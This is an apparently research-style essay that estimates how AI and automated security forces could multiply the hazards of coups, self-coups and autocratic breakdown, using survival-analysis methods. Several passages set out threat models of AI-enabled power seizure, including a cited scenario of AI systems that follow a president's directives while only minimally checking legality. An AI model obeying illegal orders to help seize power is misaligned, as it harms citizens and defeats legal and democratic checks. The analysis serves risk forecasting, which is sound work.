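The effect of nonviolent methods also changes as a campaign goes on. Nonviolent campaigns become less likely to win the longer they last. In Williamson's data, armed campaigns win at a low but fairly constant rate, because rebels need years to build an army and wear the government down. A single multiplier for nonviolent methods would therefore be too low for a new movement and too high for an old one.

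### Testing whether a multiplier is constant

The most common test uses Schoenfeld residuals. Each time a leader falls, the researcher compares him with the average of all the leaders who were still in office that day, giving more weight to those with a higher predicted hazard. Suppose defeated leaders make up 5% of that weighted average. If the leader who falls has lost a war, the residual for defeat is 0.95, and if he has not, it is −0.05. When the true multiplier is constant, these residuals show no trend over time. If they drift downward, defeated leaders are falling less and less often relative to the model's predictions, so the multiplier is shrinking.

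In 2001 the political scientists Janet Box-Steffensmeier and Christopher Zorn recommended this test and two others. A researcher can also split the data into periods and estimate a multiplier for each, or add an interaction between the factor and time, as Debs and Goemans did. In one of their examples, large military alliances last longer than small ones, but size matters less as an alliance gets older.

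Licht (2011) explains in *Change Comes with Time* that adding an interaction also changes what the original coefficient means. The 3.929 in the formula above is the log multiplier for irregular entry only on the first day, when ln(t) is zero.

Chiozza and Goemans tested their models of how leaders lose office and found no significant departure from constant multipliers. For forcible removal, the joint test of all their conflict variables gave a p-value of 0.62 when effects could change linearly with time, and 0.99 when they could change with the logarithm of time. For defeat in war alone, the p-values were 0.42 and 0.62. They didn't test irregular entry, so these results don't contradict the one for that variable.

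It also doesn't show that the multipliers are constant, because a test can miss a large change when there are few events. Among leaders of parliamentary democracies, the residuals for defeat in an international crisis had a correlation of 0.31 with time, compared with 0.04 among all leaders. The larger correlation wasn't significant (p = 0.21) because coups against these leaders are rare. The tests also measure time from the day a leader took office, so they might not detect an effect that fades after a defeat.

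Researchers often make mistakes when they try to correct for nonproportional hazards. *Proper Specification of Nonproportional Hazards Corrections in Duration Models* (Jin and Boehmke 2017) reviewed 43 political science studies. Twelve had used a correction that could be done wrong, and seven of the ten with available data had made the same error.

This error is easy to make when each row of data covers one year of a leader's tenure but the researcher measures survival in days. A leader who falls on day 40 gets ln(40) for his row, while one who survives the whole year gets ln(365). Both should have ln(40) on day 40, because both had been in office for 40 days. The mistake puts information about who fell into a variable that is supposed to predict who falls. The researcher can fix it by splitting the rows at every date on which a leader lost office.

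When Jin and Boehmke did this, 22 of 51 time-varying effects reversed direction, so that effects that had appeared to grow over time now shrank, or the reverse. One of these was from a 2004 article by Chiozza and Goemans on leaders' tenure, which had reported that presidents of democracies begin with a higher hazard than autocrats and that the difference then fades. In the corrected model, presidents begin with a lower hazard, which then rises above that of autocrats. Debs and Goemans used a similar design in 2010, so their estimate for irregular entry could have the same fault. The figures in the table above illustrate well how a multiplier can change, but they are not suitable for use in a forecast.

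### Stable countries and fragile ones

A constant multiplier raises every country's hazard in the same proportion, whatever it was to begin with. The obvious alternative is an additive model, in which a factor adds the same amount to every country's hazard:

h(t) = h₀(t) + αx

The table compares a multiplier of 10 with an addition of 0.0045 a year. The two have the same effect on a country with a baseline hazard of 0.0005.

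| Baseline hazard per year | Ten-year risk without the factor | With a multiplier of 10 | With 0.0045 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 39% | 99% | 42% |

In the fragile country, collapse becomes almost certain under one model, while the risk barely changes under the other. Someone who thinks AI could raise the risk of a coup in a stable democracy tenfold should therefore not apply the same factor to a country that already has a coup attempt every decade or two.

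The additive model isn't always the cautious choice, because its result depends on the baseline risk in the countries where the effect was estimated. Suppose a study of countries with a hazard of 0.02 a year finds that some factor doubles it, and a forecaster applies this finding to the stable country in the top row. If the factor multiplies the hazard, the country's ten-year risk rises from 0.5% to 1%. If it adds 0.02 a year, the risk rises to 18.5%. Most of the evidence on coups comes from countries with high baselines, so uncertainty about which model is right matters a great deal in forecasts for stable ones.

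The better model depends on how AI would cause the event. If AI makes existing plots more likely to succeed, it should multiply the hazard, because it adds no risk in a country where no one is plotting. If AI creates a new way to take power, such as a seizure by the head of an AI company, the additive model makes more sense.

The additive form is awkward for protective effects because, unlike a multiplier, it can produce a negative hazard. A multiplier of 0.3 would reduce the average autocracy's hazard of breakdown from 4.6% to 1.4% a year. Subtracting the same 3.2 percentage points from a hazard of 2% would put it below zero.

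The historical studies are little help in choosing between the two models. Goemans predicts that defeat has a similar proportional effect on autocrats and parliamentary leaders, but only because his formula applies one multiplier to all leaders. In his separate analyses, defeat raised the hazard in every type of regime, which is consistent with either model. Even the direction of an effect can depend on the country. In Dworschak's estimates, a divided army reduced defections where coup risk was low and probably increased them where it was high.

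### Half-automated forces

Replacement will probably be gradual, so a forecaster needs a multiplier for when machines have replaced only some of a ruler's forces. In the proportional-hazards formula, the multiplier is exp(βx), where x could be the share replaced. If replacing everyone multiplies the hazard of a self-coup by 10, then under this formula replacing half multiplies it by 3.2 and replacing a tenth multiplies it by 1.3.

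Whether a constant multiplier is right depends on how people stop a self-coup. Suppose a president needs ten units to carry one out, and a refusal by any of them is enough to stop him. Each human unit obeys with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, and machine units always obey. With ten human units, his chance of success is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%. Each human unit he replaces with a machine unit multiplies that chance by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so exp(βx) describes the effect well.

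Now suppose that he needs only six of the ten units, and that the human units watch each other and all make the same decision, with an 11% chance that they obey. His chance of success stays at 11% until he has six machine units and no longer needs the humans.

| Machine units out of ten | Chance of success if any unit can stop him | Multiplier | Chance of success if six units are enough | Multiplier |
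|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1 | 11% | 1 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.6 | 11% | 1 |
| 5 | 33% | 3.1 | 11% | 1 |
| 6 | 41% | 3.8 | 100% | 9.3 |
| 8 | 64% | 6.0 | 100% | 9.3 |
| 10 | 100% | 9.3 | 100% | 9.3 |

The probabilities are invented, and the multipliers assume that the president tries equally often in every row. But the two patterns start and end at the same values and differ by up to a factor of three in between.

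The threshold seems more accurate for soldiers, because they try to join the winning side instead of deciding independently. The smooth pattern may fit officials better, since a single prosecutor or clerk can leak a plan without knowing what anyone else will do.

A threshold would make early experience with military robots misleading. If the effect began with the sixth machine unit out of ten, a researcher who studied armies with five or fewer would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that adding a sixth would be harmless.

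Nobody knows where such a threshold would be, and it might not be near half. In Davidson's scenario of a secretly loyal minority, it is only 10%. But a ruler with ten machine units has not reached the threshold if his engineers can shut them all down.

### Beyond the range of the data

No ruler has ever been able to govern with almost no human cooperation, so forecasters have to extrapolate well beyond the historical data to estimate a multiplier for full replacement.

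In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng argue that when a question is far from the data, the answer depends mostly on the researcher's choice of model, even if the model fits the available data well. They recommend checking whether the case lies inside the "convex hull" of the data. With one variable, the hull is the range from the smallest value to the largest. With two, it is the smallest polygon without inward dents that contains every point on a scatter plot.

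A case can fall outside this polygon even if each of its values is ordinary. Suppose every ruler in a dataset who needs few taxpayers needs many soldiers, and every ruler who needs few soldiers needs many taxpayers. A ruler who needs few of both is then outside the data, although each low value appears in it separately. Full automation is this kind of case, and its values would probably also fall outside the observed range of each variable.

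Extrapolation also magnifies statistical uncertainty. Suppose a good study finds a multiplier of 0.8, with an interval from 0.7 to 0.9, when a ruler's dependence on people falls by a fifth. Removing all of that dependence means applying the multiplier five times, which gives 0.8⁵ = 0.33, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.59. This interval is too narrow because it assumes that the last fifth has the same effect as the first, and the table of machine units shows how wrong that assumption could be.

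### When the fragile governments have already fallen

Even if a factor had the same proportional effect on every government at all times, the multiplier that a researcher measures could change. Miguel Hernán, the epidemiologist who made this criticism of hazard ratios widely known, used a large trial of hormone therapy as his example in *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios* (2010). The therapy multiplied the hazard of heart disease by 1.81 in the first year, but by about 0.70 after six years. The average hazard ratio would therefore have been 1.8 if the trial had ended after one year and 1.2 if it had ended after five.

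Hernán's explanation was that women especially vulnerable to heart disease became ill early, more of them in the treated group. The remaining treated women were therefore healthier on average than the remaining untreated women, which made the treatment look safer than it was.

The same thing can happen with governments. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) gives an example with patients that is easy to adapt. Suppose half of all regimes are fragile, with a hazard of 0.10 a year, and half are solid, with a hazard of 0.02, but researchers can't tell which are which. Suppose also that some factor, such as a loyal security force, halves the hazard of every regime that has it.

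The measured multiplier starts at its true value of 0.50, then rises to 0.58 after ten years and 0.70 after 25, even though the factor's effect hasn't weakened. The multiplier rises because the factor has kept fragile regimes alive. After 25 years, they make up 27% of the protected survivors but only 12% of the unprotected ones. A researcher who ignored this would wrongly conclude that loyal forces gradually lose their value.

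Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, simulated trials with a hidden risk factor of varying strength. When fewer than 15% of participants had the event, the measured effect in any year was at most 18% too small on the logarithmic scale. Large errors occurred only when the hidden factor multiplied the hazard by 15 or more, and epidemiologists almost never find factors that strong. They also note that the hazard ratio of 0.70 in the hormone trial had a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.14, so the apparent protection may have been due to chance.

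These results suggest that the bias is small for successful coups. At the recent worldwide rate, only about 7% of countries would have one within a decade, so the fragile countries would have little time to drop out. The bias could be larger for the breakdown of autocracies, since about 37% of them would fall within a decade at their average rate. Countries may also differ in risk more than patients do. Estimates of how income affects coups imply that some poor countries have dozens of times the coup hazard of rich ones. Researchers can control for income, and Chiozza and Goemans's frailty term is meant to absorb some of the unmeasured differences, but nobody knows how large the remaining differences are.

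Some multipliers really change over time. Abrahamowicz and colleagues cite a study of kidney patients in which a transplant multiplied the risk of death by 2.8 in the first weeks, because the operation is dangerous, but by 0.3 after a year. The multiplier for leaders who seize power may also change over time. In the main simulations, a harmful factor appeared protective only when the hidden trait multiplied the hazard by at least 20. The disappearance of weak leaders therefore probably explains only part of the decline in the multiplier for irregular entry.

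### The case for using one number anyway

None of this makes a single multiplier useless. It can be a correct summary if the forecaster says what it averages over. Bartlett and colleagues show that when hazards are proportional, the multiplier equals the ratio of the logarithms of two survival probabilities:

M = ln S₁(T) / ln S₀(T)

Here S₁(T) is the chance of surviving to time T with the factor, and S₀(T) is the chance without it. When hazards aren't proportional, the ratio can still be calculated as an average multiplier for the period from now until T. It gives the right probability at T, however the risk rose and fell before then.

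A forecaster who gives an average multiplier has to state the period it covers, because the average can change a lot with the period. Davidson's views on the United States imply a hazard about 33 times his baseline during a dangerous four-year period and equal to his baseline otherwise. If the dangerous period falls within the next ten years, the average multiplier is about 33 over those four years, 14 over the next ten years and 5 over the next thirty, so forecasters who quote very different multipliers might hold the same view.

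Researchers who fit a constant multiplier to a changing effect also get an average, but they may not know what it is an average of. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this average depends on censoring, meaning how many cases leave the data before the event happens and when they leave. Two studies of the same kind of leader could therefore report different multipliers only because one study followed its leaders for longer. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* describes an average hazard ratio with a cut-off date fixed in advance, which doesn't have this problem.

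Anyone who gives a multiplier should also say which countries it covers. Suppose 20 countries have a coup hazard of 0.03 a year and 80 have a hazard of 0.001. If AI tripled the hazard in the 80 stable countries and left it unchanged in the others, the expected number of coups would rise from 0.68 to 0.84 a year. The worldwide multiplier would be only about 1.2, although the risk had tripled in four countries out of five. Bartlett and colleagues likewise defend the hazard ratio as a causal effect on a population, but reject the common reading that each individual's risk changes by that factor.

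Finally, anyone who gives a multiplier has to say which event it applies to, since a machine army could make coups rarer and self-coups more common. With all three stated, a claim such as "AI will halve the average hazard of breakdown among today's autocracies over the next ten years" is clear, and people could eventually check it.

A constant multiplier is also easier to estimate from limited data. Frantz and colleagues had only 35 regime collapses from which to estimate the effect of digital repression, so they could hardly have estimated a separate effect for every year and every level of risk.

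### What the alternatives require

The table sets out the main ways to drop the assumption of one constant multiplier.

| Form | Formula for the hazard | What a forecaster needs | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying multiplier | h₀(t) · M(t) | When the effect starts, peaks and fades | A dangerous transition followed by a settled period |
| Addition to the hazard | h₀(t) + a(t) | The yearly risk from the new route | A way of taking power with no historical rate |
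| Threshold | h₀(t) before the threshold, h₀(t) · M after it | How far replacement has gone, and the level at which refusal stops mattering | Forces that act together |
| Separate hazards by route | h₁(t) · M₁ + h₂(t) · M₂ + … | A baseline and a multiplier for each way of losing power | Effects that differ between coups, uprisings and elections |

These forms can be combined. A forecaster could have the risk of a coup by officers rise while a ruler is building a machine army and fall afterwards, and add a separate risk that an AI company seizes power. The forecaster would still need to make an assumption about whether the two risks are independent.

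For some time, researchers will have to estimate the extra numbers mostly by judgement. Suppose that 50 countries began replacing soldiers tomorrow and that this tripled their hazard of a successful coup for two years. At the recent worldwide rate, researchers would expect 0.7 coups in those 100 country-years without the effect and 2.1 with it. They would have a 12% chance of seeing no coups if the risk had tripled, and a 16% chance of seeing two or more if it hadn't changed.

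## How large a multiplier the evidence supports

A forecaster estimating a multiplier for AI has to decide how much to trust each historical comparison. Some resemble the replacement of people by machines much more closely than others, and many published estimates are probably too large.

### The comparisons side by side

Figures in brackets in the table are 95% intervals. The estimates without brackets come from rough counts or calculations and have no proper interval.

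| Change | Event | Multiplier | How long it lasts | Closeness to AI replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat in war | Forcible removal | 8.1 (4.2 to 16) | First year; averages about 2.3 over ten years | Low: the ruler still needs his soldiers |
| Defeat in a crisis short of war | Forcible removal | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.5) | First year | Low, but useful for the years when soldiers fear replacement |
| Income falls by 10% | Forcible removal | 1.3 (1.2 to 1.45) | One year | Low: the ruler has less money but needs as many people |
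| Soviet patron withdraws | Breakdown of an autocracy | 3 to 7 | About four years | High for countries that import their machines, otherwise low |
| Security forces defect | Success of a nonviolent campaign | 1.9 to 2.6 | While the campaign lasts | High, in reverse: loyal machines would rule defection out |
| Army built in a revolution | Breakdown of an autocracy | 0.2 to 0.4 | Decades | Moderate: the army is loyal, but a strong party helps too |
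| Oil income at a Gulf-state level | Breakdown of an autocracy | 0.53 (0.31 to 0.90) | As long as the income | Moderate: oil replaces taxpayers, not soldiers |
| More digital repression | Breakdown of an autocracy | 0.90 (0.69 to 1.1) | As long as the repression | Moderate: software finds opponents, but police arrest them |

Most of the multipliers above 1 come from shocks that turned people against a ruler or took away his protector, and fade within a few years. Those below 1 come from lasting advantages. Machines that obeyed a ruler would also be a lasting advantage, so the last three rows are the best guide to what would happen once he had them.

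Every row measures how rulers or regimes fall, so none shows how often elected leaders seize more power through self-coups. Self-coups are the event that AI seems most likely to make more common, and a forecaster has to rely on reasoning about how they succeed and fail.

Several well-known results are missing because nobody can convert them into a multiplier on an annual hazard. They include the figure of 46 for defections, Casey's result for Soviet clients, Przeworski's finding about rich democracies and the effect of facial recognition on unrest in China.

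### Why published effects tend to be too large

Researchers and journals favour statistically significant results, and a small study of a modest effect can usually reach significance only by overestimating it. Suppose a shock multiplies a hazard by 1.5, and many teams estimate that multiplier with a standard error of 0.34 on the log scale, the same as in Goemans's estimate for defeat in war. A team would need an estimate of at least 1.95 for the increase to be statistically significant. Only about 22% of teams would get one, and their estimates would average about 2.4. Someone who read only the significant results would think the shock more than doubled the hazard.

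In 2014 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this a type M error (M for magnitude). They recommended using outside evidence to choose a plausible true effect, then calculating how much a study of a given size would exaggerate it.

The problem is worst for estimates that barely reach significance. The effect of a rise in a country's own oil income is only about 2.3 standard errors from zero, and Burke and Leigh's combined estimate for lost growth is 2.2. The coefficient for defeat in war is less affected because it is more than six standard errors from zero.

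A simple way to discount an estimate is to decide in advance what effects are believable. Suppose that 95% of the true multipliers for political shocks lie between one quarter and 4. This is equivalent to a normal distribution for the log multiplier with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. If s is the standard error of the estimated log multiplier, then

discounted log multiplier = estimated log multiplier × 0.49 / (0.49 + s²)

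| Estimate | Published multiplier | Approximate standard error (log scale) | Discounted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat in war, first year | 8.1 | 0.34 | 5.5 |
| Defeat in a crisis | 2.4 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| Gulf-state oil income, between countries | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Gulf-state oil income, within a country | 0.07 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Discounting the two oil estimates for imprecision removes nearly all of the difference between them, because the more extreme one was so imprecise. A forecaster with different prior expectations would discount them by different amounts, but no reasonable choice would leave the 0.07 near its published value.

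This correction accounts only for chance, not for leaders like Idi Amin, who were in danger before they went to war, or for foreign armies that remove defeated governments. Accounting for those as well would bring the domestic effect of defeat well below 5.5.

### Which coup predictors survive

Researchers can also exaggerate an effect by choosing which other variables to control for. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, note that studies of coups have never settled on a standard set of controls, which may tempt researchers to pick models that support their theories. They reviewed 42 studies, collected 66 proposed causes of coups and tested them in more than three million regressions. Their monthly data covered coup attempts in 164 countries from 1952 to 2011.

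They used extreme bounds analysis, keeping the seven most commonly used variables in every model and adding every possible combination of up to three others. They called a variable robust if at least 90% of the distribution of its estimated effect across all the models lay on the same side of zero. Only eight of the 59 additional variables passed when they compared countries within the same region, and 11 of 51 passed when they compared each country with itself over time.

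They report effects as changes in the monthly probability of an attempt. Powell and Thyne's long-run rate of about 5% a year is roughly 0.42% a month, which allows an approximate conversion.

| Predictor | Multiplier, countries in the same region | Multiplier, each country over time |
|---|---|---|
| One more government crisis in the year | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| One more purge in the year | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Economy shrinks by 10% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
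| One step up the scale of state repression | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| One more general strike in the year | 1.3 | Not robust |

The figure for a shrinking economy is close to the 1.3 that Goemans found for forcible removal, even though the data and method differ, so it is one of the better-supported numbers in this field. The figures for crises and purges are less reliable because both variables are annual and unlagged, so some crises and purges may have come after that year's coup attempt rather than before it.

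Past coups also predicted new ones, at least in the regional comparison. Secure property rights and democratic neighbours were associated with fewer coup attempts. Neither income per person nor democracy was a robust predictor, and democracy's effect was statistically significant in only 1% of the regional models.

The most relevant result for AI is that no characteristic of the armed forces passed the test. Those tested included military spending, the number of soldiers and the number of separate forces into which a government had divided them. This is some reason to doubt that reorganising an army greatly changes how often people attempt coups. But Gassebner and colleagues stress that a variable can fail such a demanding test and still matter. They also studied only attempts, so a measure that made coups fail without discouraging attempts would not show up in their results. In addition,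 all the armies in their data were made up of people who could refuse an order.

### What certain success could do

The hazard of a successful coup is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds:

successful coups per year = attempts per year × chance of success

Just under half of the 457 coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's dataset succeeded. If machines had made every attempt succeed, there would have been about twice as many successful coups. Any multiplier above about 2 on the worldwide rate of successful coups therefore requires more attempts.

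Multiplying the worldwide coup rate by 10 would require about five times as many attempts, even if every attempt succeeded. That would be about 37 attempts a year, or one every ten days, compared with a historical average of 7.5 a year. Anyone who uses this multiplier should be able to explain who the additional plotters would be.

More people would probably attempt a coup if they expected to succeed. Gassebner and colleagues assume that plotters weigh what they would gain from success against what they would lose from failure, much as the dictator's kingmakers do in the oil model. Suppose success is worth 1 to a group of officers, failure is worth -4 and doing nothing is worth 0. They will act only if their chance of success is above 80%. If that chance rises from 50% to 75%, they still won't try, but if it rises to 85%, they will.

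The doubling limit is also an average over countries that have had coup attempts. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* contrasts Sudan, which had 17 coups between 1955 and 2023, with South Africa, which has had none since 1950. In a country with no attempts, nobody can observe the chance that one would succeed. If that chance were 5%, raising it to 100% would by itself multiply the hazard by 20, though the hazard might still be small.

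Established democracies are mostly in this position, so the multiplier there depends on what deters people from attempting coups. Elections alone do not seem to deter them, since Gassebner and colleagues found no robust difference in attempts between democracies and autocracies. They cite Curtis Bell, who argues that democracy affects whether coups succeed, not how often they occur. Both findings combine old democracies with new ones, which may be much easier to overthrow.

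An officer in an old, rich democracy has several reasons not to attempt a coup. His soldiers would probably refuse to take part, and he has a secure career to lose. Business owners whose property is safe have little reason to back him, and neighbouring democracies might isolate his government. Replacing soldiers with machines could remove the first obstacle, but it would not automatically remove the others.

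A president has an easier task than an officer because he already commands the army and can claim to be acting legally. In April 1992 Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress with the army's support and stayed in power for eight more years. In December 2022 another Peruvian president, Pedro Castillo, announced that he was dissolving Congress. The armed forces and police did not support him, and Congress removed him within hours. Fujimori was also far more popular, so the army's support does not explain the whole difference.

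Soldiers also affected the outcome in Tunisia and South Korea. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament in July 2021, and troops blocked the entrance to the building. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers into parliament. The soldiers did not stop members from voting to end martial law, and he lifted it the same night.

Success rates for self-coups are hard to interpret because the least promising ones are never attempted. A president who asks his generals for support and drops the idea when they refuse leaves no attempt to count. If 80% of recorded attempts succeed, making every attempt succeed would multiply the hazard of a successful self-coup by only 1.25. If half succeed, the limit is 2. But machines might also turn some abandoned plans, which had a much lower chance of success, into attempts, and that could push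 the multiplier above these limits.

### How many ways of losing power machines could close

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how much machines could protect a ruler. Chiozza and Goemans classified 495 forcible removals of leaders by who carried them out.

| Who removed the leader | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The military | 266 | 54% |
| Rebels | 51 | 10% |
| Popular protest | 27 | 5% |
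| Everyone else | 151 | 31% |

If machines had prevented all the removals by the military and nothing else had changed, 229 of the 495 removals would have remained, a multiplier of 0.46. If they had also prevented the removals by rebels and protesters, 151 would have remained, a multiplier of 0.31.

The other routes include removal by foreign armies or by members of the ruler's own government, and machines might not stop either. People who can no longer remove a ruler in one way may also try another. For example, a ruler's colleagues might try to win over the engineers who control the machines, as they would once have tried to win over generals. If closing the first three routes doubled the hazard from all the others, the multiplier would be 0.61 instead of 0.31.

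The same method works for the breakdown of autocracies. According to Frantz and colleagues' figures, coups and protests ended about half of the autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000, so preventing both would have given a multiplier of about 0.5. Between 2001 and 2017 they ended 32%, which gives a multiplier of 0.68. If a loyal force also allowed rulers to ignore every election they lost, the multiplier for the later period would fall to about 0.45.

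The oil estimate of 0.53 is close to these numbers, but the range for revolutionary regimes, 0.2 to 0.4, is lower. A multiplier as low as 0.2 would be hard to justify unless machines could also do the work of those regimes' strong parties.

### The case for ten or more

People who expect a very large multiplier for self-coups can argue that refusal was the main barrier all along, and that its importance doesn't show in historical data. A president who wants to stay for life, but knows that nobody would help him, leaves office at the end of his term, so in the data he looks the same as a president who never wanted more power.

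Several groups can stop a leader's self-coup, so replacing only one of them may not raise the risk much. Suppose soldiers, officials and the wider public would each stop 60% of attempts, independently of each other. An attempt would then have a 0.4³ = 6.4% chance of success. If machines replaced only the soldiers, the chance would rise to 16%, a multiplier of 2.5. If they made all three groups irrelevant, every attempt would succeed and the multiplier would be about 16, before counting any increase in attempts. These percentages are invented, but they show why replacing only soldiers should have a much smaller effect than automating the whole state.

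Forethought gives reasons to think that several barriers could fall at about the same time. If AI takes over AI research, progress might speed up so much that superhuman hacking, strategy and weapons design arrive close together. Forethought also imagines a popular president who fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first and only minimally check whether they are legal. Officials resign, but this only speeds up the automation, whereas in the past a mass resignation could paralyse a government. The media protest, but the courts, under pressure from the president, let him continue.

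A multiplier of 10 or more therefore requires that a substantial number of leaders would seize power if they could, and that nobody else has machines that can stop them. A leader's machines must also follow his orders even when they break the law, and must replace officials and essential workers as well as soldiers.

Even then, such a multiplier is believable only for a country with a very low baseline, such as a stable democracy.

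### The case for a number near 1

The opposing argument is that soldiers are only one of the things that keep a leader within the law. A president with robot soldiers would still face courts, opposition parties, regional governments and other countries, and would depend on whoever supplies and maintains the robots.

Forethought thinks precautions could reduce the risk of an AI-enabled coup to very low levels if work on them began straight away. For example, if several people had to authorise an operation, a president would still need other people's cooperation.

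This view gets some support from the failure of the military variables in Gassebner and colleagues' tests, and from evidence that people often find another route when one closes. A small multiplier could also be right for a long time simply because armies replace soldiers slowly.

But the law also depends on human cooperation. When a court rules against a president or a parliament votes to remove him, he loses because police and officials follow that decision instead of his orders. If machines replaced those people, the decision would matter only if the machines followed it. Someone who expects a multiplier near 1 because the law will hold must assume either that the machines will obey the courts or that enough armed people still will.

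Rivals are a stronger barrier if they control forces of their own. A regional governor with a separate police force, or a second supplier that can switch off half the army, can resist the president without needing the president's machines to obey them. But governments would have to keep that control divided while under pressure to buy quickly and coordinate their forces closely.

The case for a large multiplier is stronger in a country where only the president controls the machines than in one where several institutions do. Nobody knows which arrangement will be more common, so an estimate for self-coups should give weight to both.

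### A worked example for a self-coup

Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that replacing most soldiers and police with AI would double the hazard of a self-coup, with a 90% chance that the true multiplier is between 0.5 and 8. These numbers are illustrative. The range extends below 1 because machines that reliably refuse illegal orders could make a self-coup harder than it is today.

A lognormal distribution fits such a guess because it treats multiplying and dividing symmetrically. The range runs from a quarter of the median to four times the median. The standard deviation of the log multiplier is

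σ = ln(8/2) / 1.645 = 0.843

and the mean multiplier is

2 × exp(σ²/2) = 2.9

The mean is higher than the median because 8 is further above 2 than 0.5 is below it. Under this distribution, AI has about a 21% chance of lowering the risk and a 3% chance of multiplying it by more than 10. The top 5% of possible multipliers contribute about a fifth of the mean.

The table applies the distribution to a rough worldwide baseline of 0.6% a year, which is probably too low, and to a baseline of 0.05% a year for a stable democracy.

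| Multiplier | Ten-year risk at 0.6% a year | Ten-year risk at 0.05% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 (low end) | 3.0% | 0.25% |
| 2 (median) | 11% | 1.0% |
| 8 (high end) | 38% | 3.9% |
| Average over the whole distribution | 15% | 1.4% |

A forecaster who wants the overall probability should use the last row, not the median. The average risk depends heavily on how uncertain the forecaster is. With the same median of 2 but a range from 0.25 to 16, the mean multiplier would be 4.4. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the median and still give quite different probabilities, because one considers extreme multipliers more likely.

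### A range for each event

The ranges below are judgements based on the comparisons and limits in this section. Except where noted in the table, they are averages over the ten years after machines have replaced most soldiers and police. The ranges for autocracies assume that the machines obey the ruler. The ranges for democracies include uncertainty about whether the machines would obey the leader or the law.

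| Event | Reasonable range | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Coup while a ruler is still replacing his soldiers | 1 to 2.5 | Similar to the effect of a lost crisis, about 2.1 after discounting |
| Forcible removal of an autocrat | 0.3 to 0.9 | Closing the military, rebel and protest routes gives 0.31, but others may grow |
| Uprising that removes an autocrat | 0.3 to 0.9 | Fewer begin, and those that do cannot count on defections |
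| Breakdown of an autocracy | 0.4 to 0.9 | Oil income, digital repression and the shares of breakdowns due to coups and protests |
| Breakdown of an autocracy after a foreign supplier cuts off its machines | 2 to 5 for a few years | Soviet withdrawals, reduced for the worldwide changes of the same period |
| Self-coup in a democracy | 0.5 to 8 | No historical measurement; depends mainly on whom the machines obey |
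| Breakdown of a democracy | 0.5 to 4 | Self-coups may rise while coups by officers fall |
| Seizure of power by leaders of an AI company | No multiplier | No historical rate to multiply |

The range for the breakdown of democracies combines two routes, self-coups and coups by officers. Suppose each would otherwise account for half of breakdowns. If machines double the hazard of self-coups and halve the hazard of officer coups, the total hazard rises by a factor of only 1.25. If they instead multiply the hazard of self-coups by 8, the total rises by a factor of about 4. A country where officers have not attempted a coup for a century has very little risk of an officer coup to reduce, so its multiplier would be closer to the one for self-coups.

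Any forecast that starts from today needs to adjust these ranges further, because machines may not replace most soldiers for a long time. If the chance that they will have replaced them by the start of the period is one in four, and the multiplier is otherwise 1, the mean for self-coups falls from 2.9 to about 1.5. A forecaster who thinks replacement by then is almost certain would keep the 2.9. Disagreement about when machines will replace soldiers can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the effects.
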